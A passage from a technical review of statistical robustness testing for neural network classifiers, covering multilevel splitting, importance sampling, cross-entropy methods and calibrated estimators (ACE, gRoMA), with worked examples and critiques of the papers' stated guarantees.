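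Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, ran standard splitting on this function 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes, with ρ = 0.2. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right. Yet most runs gave a gross underestimate, and a minority of very high estimates pulled the average up. The typical error was a factor of nearly 80 with 500 samples per level and about 5 with 4,000. A tester who does only one run therefore can't count on an accurate estimate, even though the method is unbiased.

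Repeating the run helps, but a few matching results are weak evidence that the estimate is right. If more than half of all runs miss the main failure region, three independent runs will all miss it more than one time in eight. Breitung also found that the estimates from 500 runs on a standard example were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal. An error range calculated from the logarithms is therefore safer than one based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation, which can mislead.

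Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the input space into sectors around the centre, each with its own levels, so that no direction loses all its samples early. With two well-chosen sectors and 500 samples per level, the typical error fell from a factor of nearly 80 to a factor of about 3. A poor division, with the main failure region in the same sector as half of the other failure region, gave no improvement. Dividing the space is also hard in high dimensions. Splitting it by the sign of each input gives four sectors for two inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

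A classifier's margin has the same structure as Breitung's function, because it is the largest of several differences, one for each wrong class. Many perturbations might push a handwritten 4 slightly towards a 9 without ever producing one, while a few turn it into a 1. The samples could then crowd towards 9 and lose the perturbations that produce a 1. Breitung's function was designed to cause this problem. Webb and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is uncommon among failures frequent enough to check with plain Monte Carlo, but rarer failures cannot be checked that way.

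### A test with a stated error rate

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a critical probability p_c and an error rate δ. If a neighbourhood's local failure probability p is above p_c, the test should certify it with probability at most δ.

Their method discards one sample at a time. Bréhier and colleagues showed that this is the most efficient choice if the tester replaces only the discarded samples. In the example, a relative error of 10% would take about 45,000 exact draws, compared with 74,000 when discarding nine tenths at each level. The procedure, known as the Last Particle algorithm, has four steps:

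1. Draw N random perturbations.
2. Find the sample with the lowest margin, and make that margin the new level. If it is above zero, stop and refuse the certificate.
3. Replace this sample with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, after t attempted moves that must stay above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the level is still below zero after m rounds, certify the neighbourhood.

Each round reduces the probability of the region above the level by a factor of roughly 1 − 1/N. If every replacement is an exact, independent draw, the number of rounds needed to reach zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). This holds for any N, even N = 2, so the guarantee does not depend on having a large sample. Tit and colleagues set m so that a neighbourhood with p = p_c would last m rounds with probability δ. If p is higher, it is even less likely to last that long. The required numbers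 of rounds are:

| p_c | N | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 | 56 | 64 | 69 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 | 489 | 512 | 529 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 | 154 | 167 | 177 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 20 | 1,430 | 1,470 | 1,499 |

A test with p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ should not certify the neighbourhood whose failure probability is one in a billion. With N = 2, the samples reach zero after 41 rounds on average, and the chance that they last all 64 rounds without reaching zero is 0.07%. At 40 moves per round, the test uses at most about 2,600 network calls. The zero-failure rule would need 46 billion samples with no failures for the same p_c and δ.

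The small sample makes the test strict. With N = 2 and δ = 0.01, a neighbourhood's failure probability must be about 7,000 times smaller than p_c for it to have an even chance of a certificate. With N = 20, 13 times smaller is enough, but the test takes eight times as many rounds. Tit and colleagues do not consider it harmful to refuse these certificates, because the test does so only after finding real counterexamples and always certifies a neighbourhood that has none.

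With N = 2, the method is much better as a test than as an estimator. Each round halves the running estimate, so 41 rounds give 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, about 2,000 times too low. As in Kanjilal and Bect's experiment, the average over many runs is correct only because a few runs give much higher values.

### Does the error rate hold in practice?

The stated δ relies on exact replacements, but the algorithm approximates them by making t moves from an existing sample. Tit and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks exponentially as t grows, if a single proposal can reach any part of the space with at least some minimum probability. Their result does not give the t needed for a particular network. With N = 2, there is only one survivor to copy, so the moves alone must produce a sample independent of it.

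They use moves suited to this purpose. Each perturbation corresponds to a list of normally distributed random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into a point in the neighbourhood. A move mixes this list, g, with fresh random numbers z:

$$g' = \frac{g + s\,z}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The new list has the same normal distribution as the old one, and the point it produces always lies in the neighbourhood. The algorithm therefore rejects a move only if the margin is too low. The strength s controls how far each move goes. For a linear score, where exact draws are possible, Tit and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times and plotted its error rates for p_c = 10⁻³⁰. At δ = 0.01, the test took 167 calls with N = 2 and 1,470 with N = 20.

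Trained networks are a harder test. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, with five properties each, which makes 225 cases. Tit and colleagues used N = 2, t = 40 and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared the results with those of ERAN, an exact verifier. ERAN settled 219 cases. The sampling test certified all 107 properties that ERAN proved, but also 9 of the 112 that ERAN found to be violated. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

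Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to p_c not being low enough, which would mean that the failure probabilities are below 10⁻⁵⁰. But these networks have only five inputs, so a cube that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input region has sides one ten-billionth as long as the range of each input. If the missed failure regions are larger than that, 40 moves per round were too few to find them, and the error rate was well above its nominal value. Ten runs with the same answer do not rule this out, because a misleading margin can trap all of them.

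On MNIST, they compared their test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that can prove robustness but may fail to prove it for some robust images. With p_c = 10⁻³⁵, the two methods certified these shares of images:

| ℓ∞ radius | DeepPoly | Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The sampling test took about one second per run, and DeepPoly took six to nine seconds. The share of images with no counterexample at all must lie between the two columns, because DeepPoly certifies only robust images and the sampling test certifies every robust image. At a radius of 0.1, that share is between 22% and 85%.

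The method also runs on large networks. It was tested on 100 ImageNet photographs with the image classifiers ResNet50 and MobileNet. With p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and t = 20, it averaged 1,000 to 1,600 network calls per image. At a radius of 0.02, it certified 81% of images for ResNet50 and 71% for MobileNet. At 0.06, it certified 59% and 50%.

It is uncertain whether 20 moves are enough for images of this size. Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves per copy for acceptable accuracy on MNIST, and more on CIFAR-10. The two kinds of move differ, so these numbers are not directly comparable, but larger images generally need more moves. Repeating the test with a much larger t can reveal a problem if certificates disappear, but it cannot prove that the original δ was correct.

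Tit and colleagues point out two other limitations. The rounds must run one after another, which makes poor use of graphics cards unless the tester processes many images in parallel. The moves also don't use the network's gradient, which is quick to compute and shows which direction raises the margin.

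## Can gradients or learned guides find failures faster?

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures through many small random moves. A tester who already knows roughly where the failures lie can instead use importance sampling, which draws samples near the failures and reweights them to correct the resulting bias.

Let f be the probability density of ordinary perturbations, q the density of the new sampling distribution and s(x) the margin. The local failure probability is then

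$$p=\int_{s(x)\ge 0} f(x)\,dx=\int_{s(x)\ge 0}\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over samples from q, in which each failure has weight f(x)/q(x) and each harmless sample has weight zero. It equals p for any q that can produce every failure, but the variance depends heavily on q. The ideal q is f restricted to the failures. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would be enough, but writing down this density requires knowing p.

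### Moving the centre to the failures

In the running example, with a failure probability of about one in a billion, suppose that the margin depends only on the perturbation's position z along one direction, so that s = z − 6 and z has a standard normal distribution. Failures begin at z = 6. If the tester moves the centre of the sampling distribution from 0 to 6, half of all samples fail, and a failure at z gets the weight

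$$\frac{f(z)}{q(z)} = e^{18-6z}$$

This weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at z = 6 and 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ at z = 7. The relative variance of the estimate is 6.87/n, so 1,000 samples give a relative error of about 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 150 billion samples for the same accuracy. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸, 1,000 samples around the new boundary would give an error of 10%. The number of inputs does not affect the error, because the weight depends only on z.

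If the network also fails when z is −6 or less, the true failure probability doubles to 1.97 × 10⁻⁹, but a tester who samples around 6 will still estimate about 0.99 × 10⁻⁹. Each sample has a 1.8 × 10⁻³³ chance of landing in the second region. The error estimated from the spread of the weights is still 8%, and repeated runs agree, so the tester has no sign that the estimate misses half the failure probability.

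The estimator remains correct on average, but only because of samples that will never occur in practice. A sample at −6 would have a weight of about 3 × 10²³ and would raise the estimated probability from a run of 1,000 samples to about 3 × 10²⁰. Sampling half the points around 6 and half around −6 brings the true error back to 8%. The tester therefore has to find every region that matters before sampling begins.

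### Finding every dominating point

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* offers a systematic search for networks with normally distributed inputs. It looks for dominating points, each of which is the most likely failure in some part of the input space. If the perturbations have a standard normal distribution, the search works as follows:

1. Find the failure closest to the centre, which is also the most likely one. Call it a₁.
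2. Draw a plane through a₁ at right angles to the line from the centre, and exclude everything on or beyond it.
3. Find the closest failure in the remaining space, and exclude the region beyond its plane as well.
4. Repeat until no failures remain.

The sampling distribution is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centered at each of the r dominating points. The planes ensure that no failure can have a weight above r·exp(−|a₁|²/2). In the example with two regions, the search finds 6 and −6, so no weight can exceed about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

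Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This suits networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and fixing these variables makes the whole network linear. The method also handles convolutional, normalisation and pooling layers, as well as random forests. It can leave out a final softmax, because comparing the class scores gives the same answer.

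The accompanying theorem covers piecewise linear models with normally distributed inputs, and an extension covers mixtures of normal distributions. As the threshold for failure rises, p shrinks exponentially, but the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially. This result describes behavior in the limit, so it does not give the number of samples needed for a particular network.

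The largest test used a classifier of telescope images with 10 input numbers and two hidden layers with 20 neurons. For one nominal input with normally distributed noise, the search found 217 dominating points, and 50,000 samples then gave tight confidence intervals at every noise level tried. The search required solving at least 217 optimisation problems, plus one more to show that no failures remained. The paper doesn't report solving times. The size of each problem grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

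The first search alone has to find the nearest counterexample in the ℓ2 norm, which is what an exact robustness oracle does. Blohm and colleagues found an exact verifier too slow for repeated runs even on small MNIST networks, so hundreds of such searches per image are unlikely to be practical for larger networks. Where the searches are feasible, they give the tester a proof that no failure region is missing, which no other method in this section provides.

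### Following the gradient

Tit and colleagues keep the staged approach of splitting but use the network's gradient, which splitting ignores, to choose the moves.

Splitting has a hard cut-off at each level, which gives a gradient nothing to follow. Their method replaces it with a gradual penalty. Let V(x) be the distance of the margin below zero, or zero for a failure. At each stage, the samples follow a density proportional to

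$$f(x)\,e^{-\beta V(x)}$$

When β = 0, the samples are ordinary perturbations, and as β grows without limit, only failures remain. In the running example, raising β from 0 to 3 moves the average margin from −6 to about −3. The final estimate is the product of each stage's average penalty factor and the share of failures among the last samples. As with splitting, an estimate above zero therefore means the last samples include at least one counterexample.

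The moves use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that treats each sample like a ball on a hilly surface, where lower points are more probable. It gives the ball a random push and simulates its path for a few steps, using the gradient as the slope. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. A simpler variant, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, takes only one step per move.

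The first tests used a linear score with a known failure probability. When that probability was 10⁻⁶, the gradient helped if the budget of calls was small, but its advantage disappeared as the budget grew. When it was 10⁻¹², the gradient-informed methods were clearly more accurate, even with larger budgets.

Three trained networks followed, all with uniform noise around a correctly classified image:

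| Network | Radius of noise (ℓ∞) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.15 | 10 gradient-informed moves per stage were enough, while splitting needed at least 500 per level |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet (3.4 million parameters) | 0.13 | Methods without the gradient tended to underestimate |
| ResNet18, ImageNet (11 million parameters) | 0.01 | Splitting returned zero, even with many samples and moves |

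The reduction in network calls is smaller than the fiftyfold reduction in moves, because each gradient counts as two calls, a Hamiltonian move can take several steps, and the method usually needs more stages than splitting. For the one-in-a-billion example, a typical setting leads to about 18 stages. By a rough count, 10 one-step moves per stage then take 360 calls per sample, about 14 times fewer than the 5,000 for splitting with 500 moves at each of ten levels.

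The evidence from MNIST is stronger than the evidence from ImageNet. The MNIST reference value came from a long run of the gradient-informed method itself, but the other methods also converged to it when they had enough moves. For ImageNet, Tit and colleagues tested one image per network and had no independent reference. Even so, splitting returned zero on ResNet18 in a neighbourhood where the gradient-informed runs found counterexamples, which shows that it can wrongly return zero on a large network.

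Gradients also do not solve the problem of separate failure regions, because each move still starts from an existing sample.

### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method learns the sampling distribution from its own results, so it needs neither mixed-integer programs nor gradients. In each round, the tester draws samples and keeps those with the highest margins, often the top 10%. The tester then fits a new distribution to them, using weights that correct for the distribution they were drawn from. In the running example, with a normal distribution of fixed width and plenty of samples, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 6.2 over four rounds, after which the distribution is ready for importance sampling.

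When failures lie at both 6 and −6, the best samples fall on both sides and average near zero, so this distribution hardly moves. A mixture of distributions can cover both regions, but the tester has to choose how many to include, and some may move to the same region.

High dimension causes another problem. The weight of a sample is a ratio of two densities, and small mismatches multiply across the inputs. Suppose the fitted distribution is 10% too wide in every input but otherwise matches the target. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative, is then 97% of the actual number with 2 inputs, 22% with 100, and about six in a million with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

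A few samples with huge weights then determine both the result and the next fitted distribution. Moving only the centre avoids this because the widths stay the same. But a method that also learns the shape of the distribution must estimate many values, since a full covariance matrix for 784 inputs has more than 300,000 separate entries.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) demonstrates the effect on a linear score like the one in the running example. The true failure probability is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ for any number of inputs. With 80 inputs, a version of splitting that fits a single sampling distribution at each level estimated it at 5.56 × 10⁻¹². A cross-entropy method with several distributions gave 4.83 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the true value.

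Their own method, subset adaptive importance sampling, gave 2.13 × 10⁻⁴. It raises the required margin in stages, as splitting does, while several normal distributions learn in parallel. Three features keep the weights under control:

- The weight of each sample depends on the whole mixture, not only on the distribution that produced it.
- If the effective sample size falls below half, the algorithm reduces the differences between weights before it fits the next distributions.
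- It pulls each fitted shape towards a sphere, which needs far fewer data to estimate.

On a function with four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the method found all four regions, while the competing cross-entropy method found only two. The method needs enough distributions to be accurate. With 200 samples per distribution in each round, its typical error fell from 34% with two distributions to 4.5% with four.

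### Searching for separate regions

In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) search for the failure regions before fitting anything. A single chain of samples moves towards higher margins until it reaches a failure or gets stuck. The algorithm stores the chain's end point and starts another chain, which must stay out of the areas already explored.

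The algorithm checks the midpoint between a new point and a stored one to decide whether the new point belongs to an explored area. If the midpoint has a lower margin than both points, the algorithm treats them as being in separate areas. It then runs further chains to explore each failure region and fits a mixture to their samples for the final importance sampling.

They compared this with an improved cross-entropy method over 100 runs per problem. The table gives the average estimates, with the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average:

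| Problem | Inputs | Reference value | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breitung's function | 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| Breitung's function | 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
| Two masses on springs | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ (6%) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (12%) |

The masses on springs have two separate failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. The cross-entropy runs differed by only 6%, but their average estimate was less than a third of the true value. As in the example with failures at 6 and −6, the results gave no sign that the estimate was wrong.

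By default, the niching search stops after about ten starting points. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the method is almost certain to underestimate the failure probability if the number of important regions exceeds this limit. The small telescope classifier has 217 dominating points, which suggests that the failures of a neural network can have a much more complicated shape than those in these test problems. The points need not lie in separate regions, however, since one curved region can have many of them.

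Neither paper tests its method on a neural network. Helal and Elvira used four mathematical functions with up to 100 inputs, while Kinnear and DiazDelaO used functions, mechanical models and a model of financial losses with up to 300 inputs. MNIST classifiers take 784 inputs, and ImageNet classifiers commonly take about 150,000.

### A learned distance to known failures

The methods so far all rely on the margin to show how close a sample is to failure. *SCARCE* replaces it with a score learned from examples of failures and normal inputs. This is mainly useful where no natural margin exists, as with harmful answers from a language model. The method has three stages:

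1. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers. Failures and normal inputs should end up in different areas of the resulting space.
2. A "geometric ruler" measures how close each point is to the known failures. One ruler measures progress along the line from the average normal input to the average failure. Another measures the distance to the cluster of failures and allows for the shape of that cluster.
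3. Multilevel splitting uses this measurement as its score, and stops when it reaches a chosen failure threshold.

The result is the probability that the learned score exceeds the threshold. It equals the failure probability only if the inputs above the threshold are exactly the failures, which is true by definition when the score is the margin. A sample can pass the threshold on a learned score without being a counterexample, so the tester still has to check the final samples by running the network on them.

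The MNIST experiment tried 13 rulers on 50 images and then tested the best five on 100 others. The baseline was a version of splitting whose number of moves had been tuned by a grid search. The plain Monte Carlo reference, from a million perturbations per image, averaged 0.403%:

| Method | Average estimate | Average absolute error (percentage points) | Network calls per image |
|---|---|---|---|
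| Five best rulers | 0.402% to 0.403% | 0.0011 to 0.0015 | 661,000 to 715,000 |
| Tuned splitting | 0.964% | 0.572 | 447,000 |

The error is about 400 to 500 times lower than the baseline's, but the baseline was very inaccurate. Always estimating zero would have given an average error of 0.403 percentage points, lower than the baseline's 0.572. Plain Monte Carlo with 667,000 samples per image would have had an expected error of at most about 0.01 points, more than 50 times lower than the baseline's.

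These failures were not rare either, occurring at an average rate of one in 250. Plain Monte Carlo works well at that rate, and SCARCE used only about a third fewer calls than the million used to compute the reference. The experiment shows that a learned score can guide splitting accurately on MNIST, but not for failures as rare as one in a billion. The method also needs known failures to learn from. Random perturbations supplied them here, but if failures were one in a billion, a tester would first have to find some by another method, such as an attack.

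### Does the guarantee rule out underestimation?

*SCARCE* comes with a statistical guarantee that holds at every level of the splitting procedure at once, so the tester may stop early. Let P_l be the true probability of reaching level l and P̂_l the estimate. For any δ,

$$\Pr\left[\hat P_l \le \frac{P_l}{\delta}\ \text{ for all } l\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate ever reaches 20 times the true probability. The inequality does not limit underestimation. If the true probability is one in a thousand, an estimate of one in a trillion or even zero satisfies it.

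Rearranging the inequality gives P_l ≥ δP̂_l, a lower limit on the failure probability. An estimate of 0.4% would show that the true value is at least 0.02%, but a safety case needs an upper limit. The paper's appendix nevertheless calls the reported probability a "statistically valid upper bound", which does not follow from the theorem.

The proof assumes that the estimate at each level is, on average, no higher than the true conditional probability. The paper calls such an estimate "conservative", although in safety work a conservative estimate of risk errs on the high side. The assumption is also doubtful. At each intermediate level, the algorithm records a fixed share, such as 10%, and the assumption requires the true share to be at least that large. Because the algorithm sets the level from a random sample, the true share will fall slightly below 10% about half the time. With many samples,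 the shortfall is small and matters little compared with a factor of 20.

Underestimation can therefore go undetected if the learned score misses a type of failure that was absent from the training examples. In the MNIST experiment, the five rulers produced between zero and two false negatives on the 100 test images. This is some evidence against gross underestimation, but only for failures common enough to appear among a million random perturbations.

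## How are local estimates turned into a figure for the whole network?

A cumulative robustness curve needs a local failure probability for every nominal input in a large sample, and multilevel splitting is too slow to estimate them all. One splitting estimate took about 104 seconds in an experiment by Li and colleagues. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 nominal inputs are enough to measure the share of robust inputs to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, which would take 21 hours at that speed. Measuring it to within one point with 99% confidence would take 26,500 inputs and about a month.

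Li and colleagues therefore run splitting on a few dozen inputs and predict the results for the rest. Their algorithm, ACE (adaptive multilevel splitting calibrated estimation), fits a normal distribution to the margins around each input and uses the distribution's tail as a first guess. The tool gRoMA also fits normal distributions, but averages the results by class and doesn't check them against splitting.

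### How ACE works

1. Draw N nominal inputs from the character generator.
2. Run the network on M random perturbations of each input, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their margins. The experiments used M = 200.
3. Compute q = 1 − Φ(−μ/σ), the probability that a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation exceeds zero.
4. Run splitting on N₀ of the inputs to estimate their local failure probabilities p.
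5. Fit a straight line, log p = a + b log q, to these N₀ inputs.
6. Use the line to predict log p for the other inputs, and attach a standard deviation to each prediction.
7. For each local threshold t, average the probabilities that the inputs have a local failure probability of at most t.

If m_i is the estimate of log p for input i and s_i is its standard deviation, the last step gives the cumulative robustness curve:

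$$R(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log t-m_i}{s_i}\right)$$

In the running example, the margins have mean −6 and standard deviation 1, so q is about one in a billion. Suppose the line, in base-10 logarithms, has a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. The prediction for p is then 10⁻⁷·⁶, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the prediction has a standard deviation of one power of ten, this input adds 0.73 to the count of robust inputs at t = 10⁻⁷ and 0.008 at t = 10⁻¹⁰.

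If the normal approximation were exact, the line would have a = 0 and b = 1. Calibration corrects errors that follow the same pattern for all inputs, such as tails that are always too heavy, but not errors that affect only a few inputs, such as a small pocket of counterexamples that none of the 200 perturbations reaches.

### Why the normal approximation fails first in the tail

For a small radius, the margin h changes almost linearly with the perturbation Δ:

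$$h(x+\Delta)\approx h(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Delta_j\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}$$

This is a sum of d independent random terms, one for each input value. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to normal if d is large and no small group of terms dominates. Li and colleagues found that the approximation improves as the radius shrinks. The approximation also requires the scores from before the softmax, because the softmax would squeeze them into the range from 0 to 1.

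But the central limit theorem mainly describes the middle of the distribution. Suppose that only 12 pixels affect the margin, all equally, and that the noise on each is uniform. If the margin again has mean −6 and standard deviation 1, it can never rise above zero. The normal tail still predicts failures:

| Margin at least | Standard deviations above the mean | Normal prediction | True probability |
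|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 2.28% | 2.23% |
| −3 | 3 | 0.135% | 0.101% |
| −2 | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| −1 | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

At two standard deviations, the prediction is almost right. At five, it is 137 times too high.

The approximation can also make a network look safer than it is. The margin is the largest of several differences, and the largest of several normal variables is not normal. Suppose there are two wrong classes, and each difference independently has mean −6 and standard deviation 1. The true failure probability is 1.97 × 10⁻⁹. A normal distribution fitted to the larger difference gives 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 86 times too low.

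Random error in the fit adds to this. With 200 perturbations, the estimate of σ is typically off by about 5%. An error of that size changed the earlier estimate of one in a billion by a factor of five.

### The Omniglot experiment

Li and colleagues tested ACE on DCN4, a highly ranked classifier for Omniglot characters, using generated images of 28 × 28 pixels in 50 classes. They used the prediction-change check and uniform noise within an ℓ∞ radius, but don't state the radius for this comparison. They repeated each setting 30 times. The table shows the average share of robust inputs in per cent, with the standard deviation between repeats in brackets:

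| Method | Inputs | Inputs split | Seconds | t = 10⁻¹⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 25 | none | 7,357 | – | – | 96.7 (4.5) |
| Splitting alone | 70 | 70 | 7,262 | 76.4 (4.7) | 87.6 (3.5) | 94.9 (2.7) |
| ACE | 100 | 20 | 2,173 | 74.0 (6.7) | 86.7 (4.4) | 95.2 (2.4) |
| ACE | 100 | 60 | 6,512 | 76.1 (5.0) | 88.7 (3.2) | 95.3 (2.1) |
| ACE | 800 | 60 | 6,878 | 73.5 (2.8) | 86.4 (0.9) | 95.0 (0.4) |

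Plain Monte Carlo used 100,000 perturbations per input, so an input with a failure probability of exactly t = 10⁻⁵ would produce one failure on average. The method could not resolve the two lower thresholds.

The last row gives three points on the cumulative robustness curve. About 5% of inputs have a local failure probability above 10⁻⁵, another 8.6% have one between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵, and 12.9% have one between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. A tester who requires 90% of inputs to be robust would therefore accept this network at t = 10⁻⁵ and reject it at t = 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues also plotted separate curves for ten of the classes at several radii, each from a single run.

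Going from 100 to 800 inputs added only 366 seconds, or about half a second per input, which is 200 times faster than splitting. The extra inputs helped most at the highest threshold. To match ACE's standard deviation at t = 10⁻⁵, splitting alone would need about 3,200 inputs and take 48 times as long as ACE. At t = 10⁻¹⁵, it would need about 200 inputs and take three times as long.

The benefit shrinks because the regression becomes the main source of error. If the local failure probabilities of 800 inputs were known exactly, the choice of inputs alone would cause a standard deviation of 1.6 points at t = 10⁻¹⁵. ACE's standard deviation was 2.8 points, and it hardly changed between 400 and 800 inputs.

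### Is ACE unbiased?

Li and colleagues describe all three methods as unbiased and conclude that the one with the smallest standard deviation should be the most accurate. Their results cast doubt on this. At t = 10⁻¹⁵, ACE averaged 73.5% with both 400 and 800 inputs, while splitting averaged 76.4%. Over 30 repeats, the standard error of the difference between splitting and ACE with 800 inputs is 1.0 point, so their averages are nearly three standard errors apart. The gap is 1.8 standard errors at t = 10⁻¹⁰ and negligible at t = 10⁻⁵.

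This is only suggestive, because the table allows many such comparisons and one may look large by chance. But if 76.4% were the true value, ACE's typical total error would be about 4.0 points, compared with 4.7 for splitting, and most of ACE's advantage at this threshold would disappear.

Splitting may also give a biased count of the inputs whose local failure probability is below a threshold, even if its estimate of each probability is unbiased. Suppose the threshold is t and an input's true failure probability is 2t. If splitting returns 0.5t in 60% of runs and 4.25t in the other 40%, its estimates average 2t, but most runs wrongly count the input as robust.

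*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that this problem is general. If the outer calculation depends nonlinearly on an inner estimate, the result is generally biased, and a larger outer sample does not remove the bias unless the inner estimates also improve. A plain average such as R_avg is linear, so it avoids the problem.

The splitting settings add to the doubt. Li and colleagues used 200 samples and only 10 moves per level, whereas Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves for acceptable accuracy on MNIST images of the same size. The true share at t = 10⁻¹⁵ is unknown, so the experiment shows only how closely ACE reproduces a quick version of splitting.

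Splitting also stopped after 20 levels, which correspond to a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. About three quarters of the inputs had probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵, so many may have reached this limit. If splitting returns zero for an input, that estimate has no logarithm and cannot be used in the regression, and the published algorithm has no step for this case. Leaving such inputs out would fit the line only to the more fragile inputs, while giving them all the value 10⁻²⁰ would flatten the line's lower end.

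Li and colleagues checked the regression at radii of 0.05 and 0.1. The normal tail alone correlated strongly with the splitting results, and calibration on 40 inputs improved the fit for the others. Inputs with very small probabilities strayed visibly from the line, which Li and colleagues attribute to the plot's logarithmic scale. But deviations on that scale matter for a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, because a factor of 1,000 can move an input across it.

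ACE's curve should not be extended to t = 0. Its formula gives every input a positive failure probability, so the curve always falls to zero as t shrinks, whereas the true curve levels off at the share of inputs whose local failure probability is exactly zero.

### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues present ACE within a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, which requires an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They use Hoeffding's inequality to show that plain Monte Carlo can meet this requirement, then introduce ACE as a more efficient algorithm without proving that it also meets the requirement.

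Hoeffding's inequality can still cover part of the procedure, because the other 740 inputs are an independent sample once the line is fixed. With probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), the line's average prediction for these inputs is within five points of its average over the whole input distribution. The inequality does not cover errors in the line itself, which would affect both averages.

A tester could measure the line's error by running splitting on a fresh random sample of inputs and comparing the results with the line's predictions. This would take many more splitting runs, and a correction based on that error would be only as accurate as splitting.

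The evidence also comes from one network and one kind of data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified local robustness can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed, so a second training run of DCN4 might give a different curve. The choice of uniform noise also matters. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues against fixing the perturbation distribution in advance and instead learns one from data.

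### gRoMA: an average for each class

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates robustness separately for each class. It draws images of the class, discards those that the network misclassifies, computes a local score for each remaining image and averages the scores.

The local scores come from RoMA, an earlier method by the same group. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, count a perturbed input as a failure only if the network gives a wrong class a prediction confidence above a chosen limit, such as 60%. They reason that a safety-critical system can warn its operator when confidence is low. RoMA works as follows:

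1. Run the network on about 1,000 random perturbations, and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong class.
2. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether the values could come from a normal distribution and gives extra weight to the tails.
3. If the test rejects normality, apply a Box–Cox transformation to the values and test again. This replaces each value v by (v^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln v if λ = 0, with λ chosen to make the result as normal as possible.
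4. If the test still rejects normality, return "Fail".
5. Otherwise, use the mean and standard deviation to calculate the probability of exceeding the limit, after transforming the limit in the same way.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of roughly 4%.

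Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed the first test, meaning that their values were normally distributed. RoMA uses confidences taken after the softmax, which may explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. With the transformation, RoMA returned a score for 90.48% of images at a radius of 0.04, and for 82% in an experiment with several radii.

Leaving out the images without a score can distort an average. At a radius of 0.04, the average failure probability across the ten classes was 1.6%. If the missing 9.5% of images failed under 20% of perturbations, the true average would be 3.4%. Levy and Katz suggest that a larger sample can sometimes avoid a rejection by the normality test, but it also makes the test better at detecting values that are not normally distributed.

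Passing the normality test is weak evidence about very rare failures. With 1,000 samples, the 12-pixel example would usually pass, although the normal approximation overstates its tail probability at five standard deviations by a factor of 137. A pass means only that the test found no departure from normality, so it does not guarantee sound scores, although Levy and Katz say it does. ACE has no such test, but its comparison with splitting does examine the tail.

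### Do gRoMA's error limits hold?

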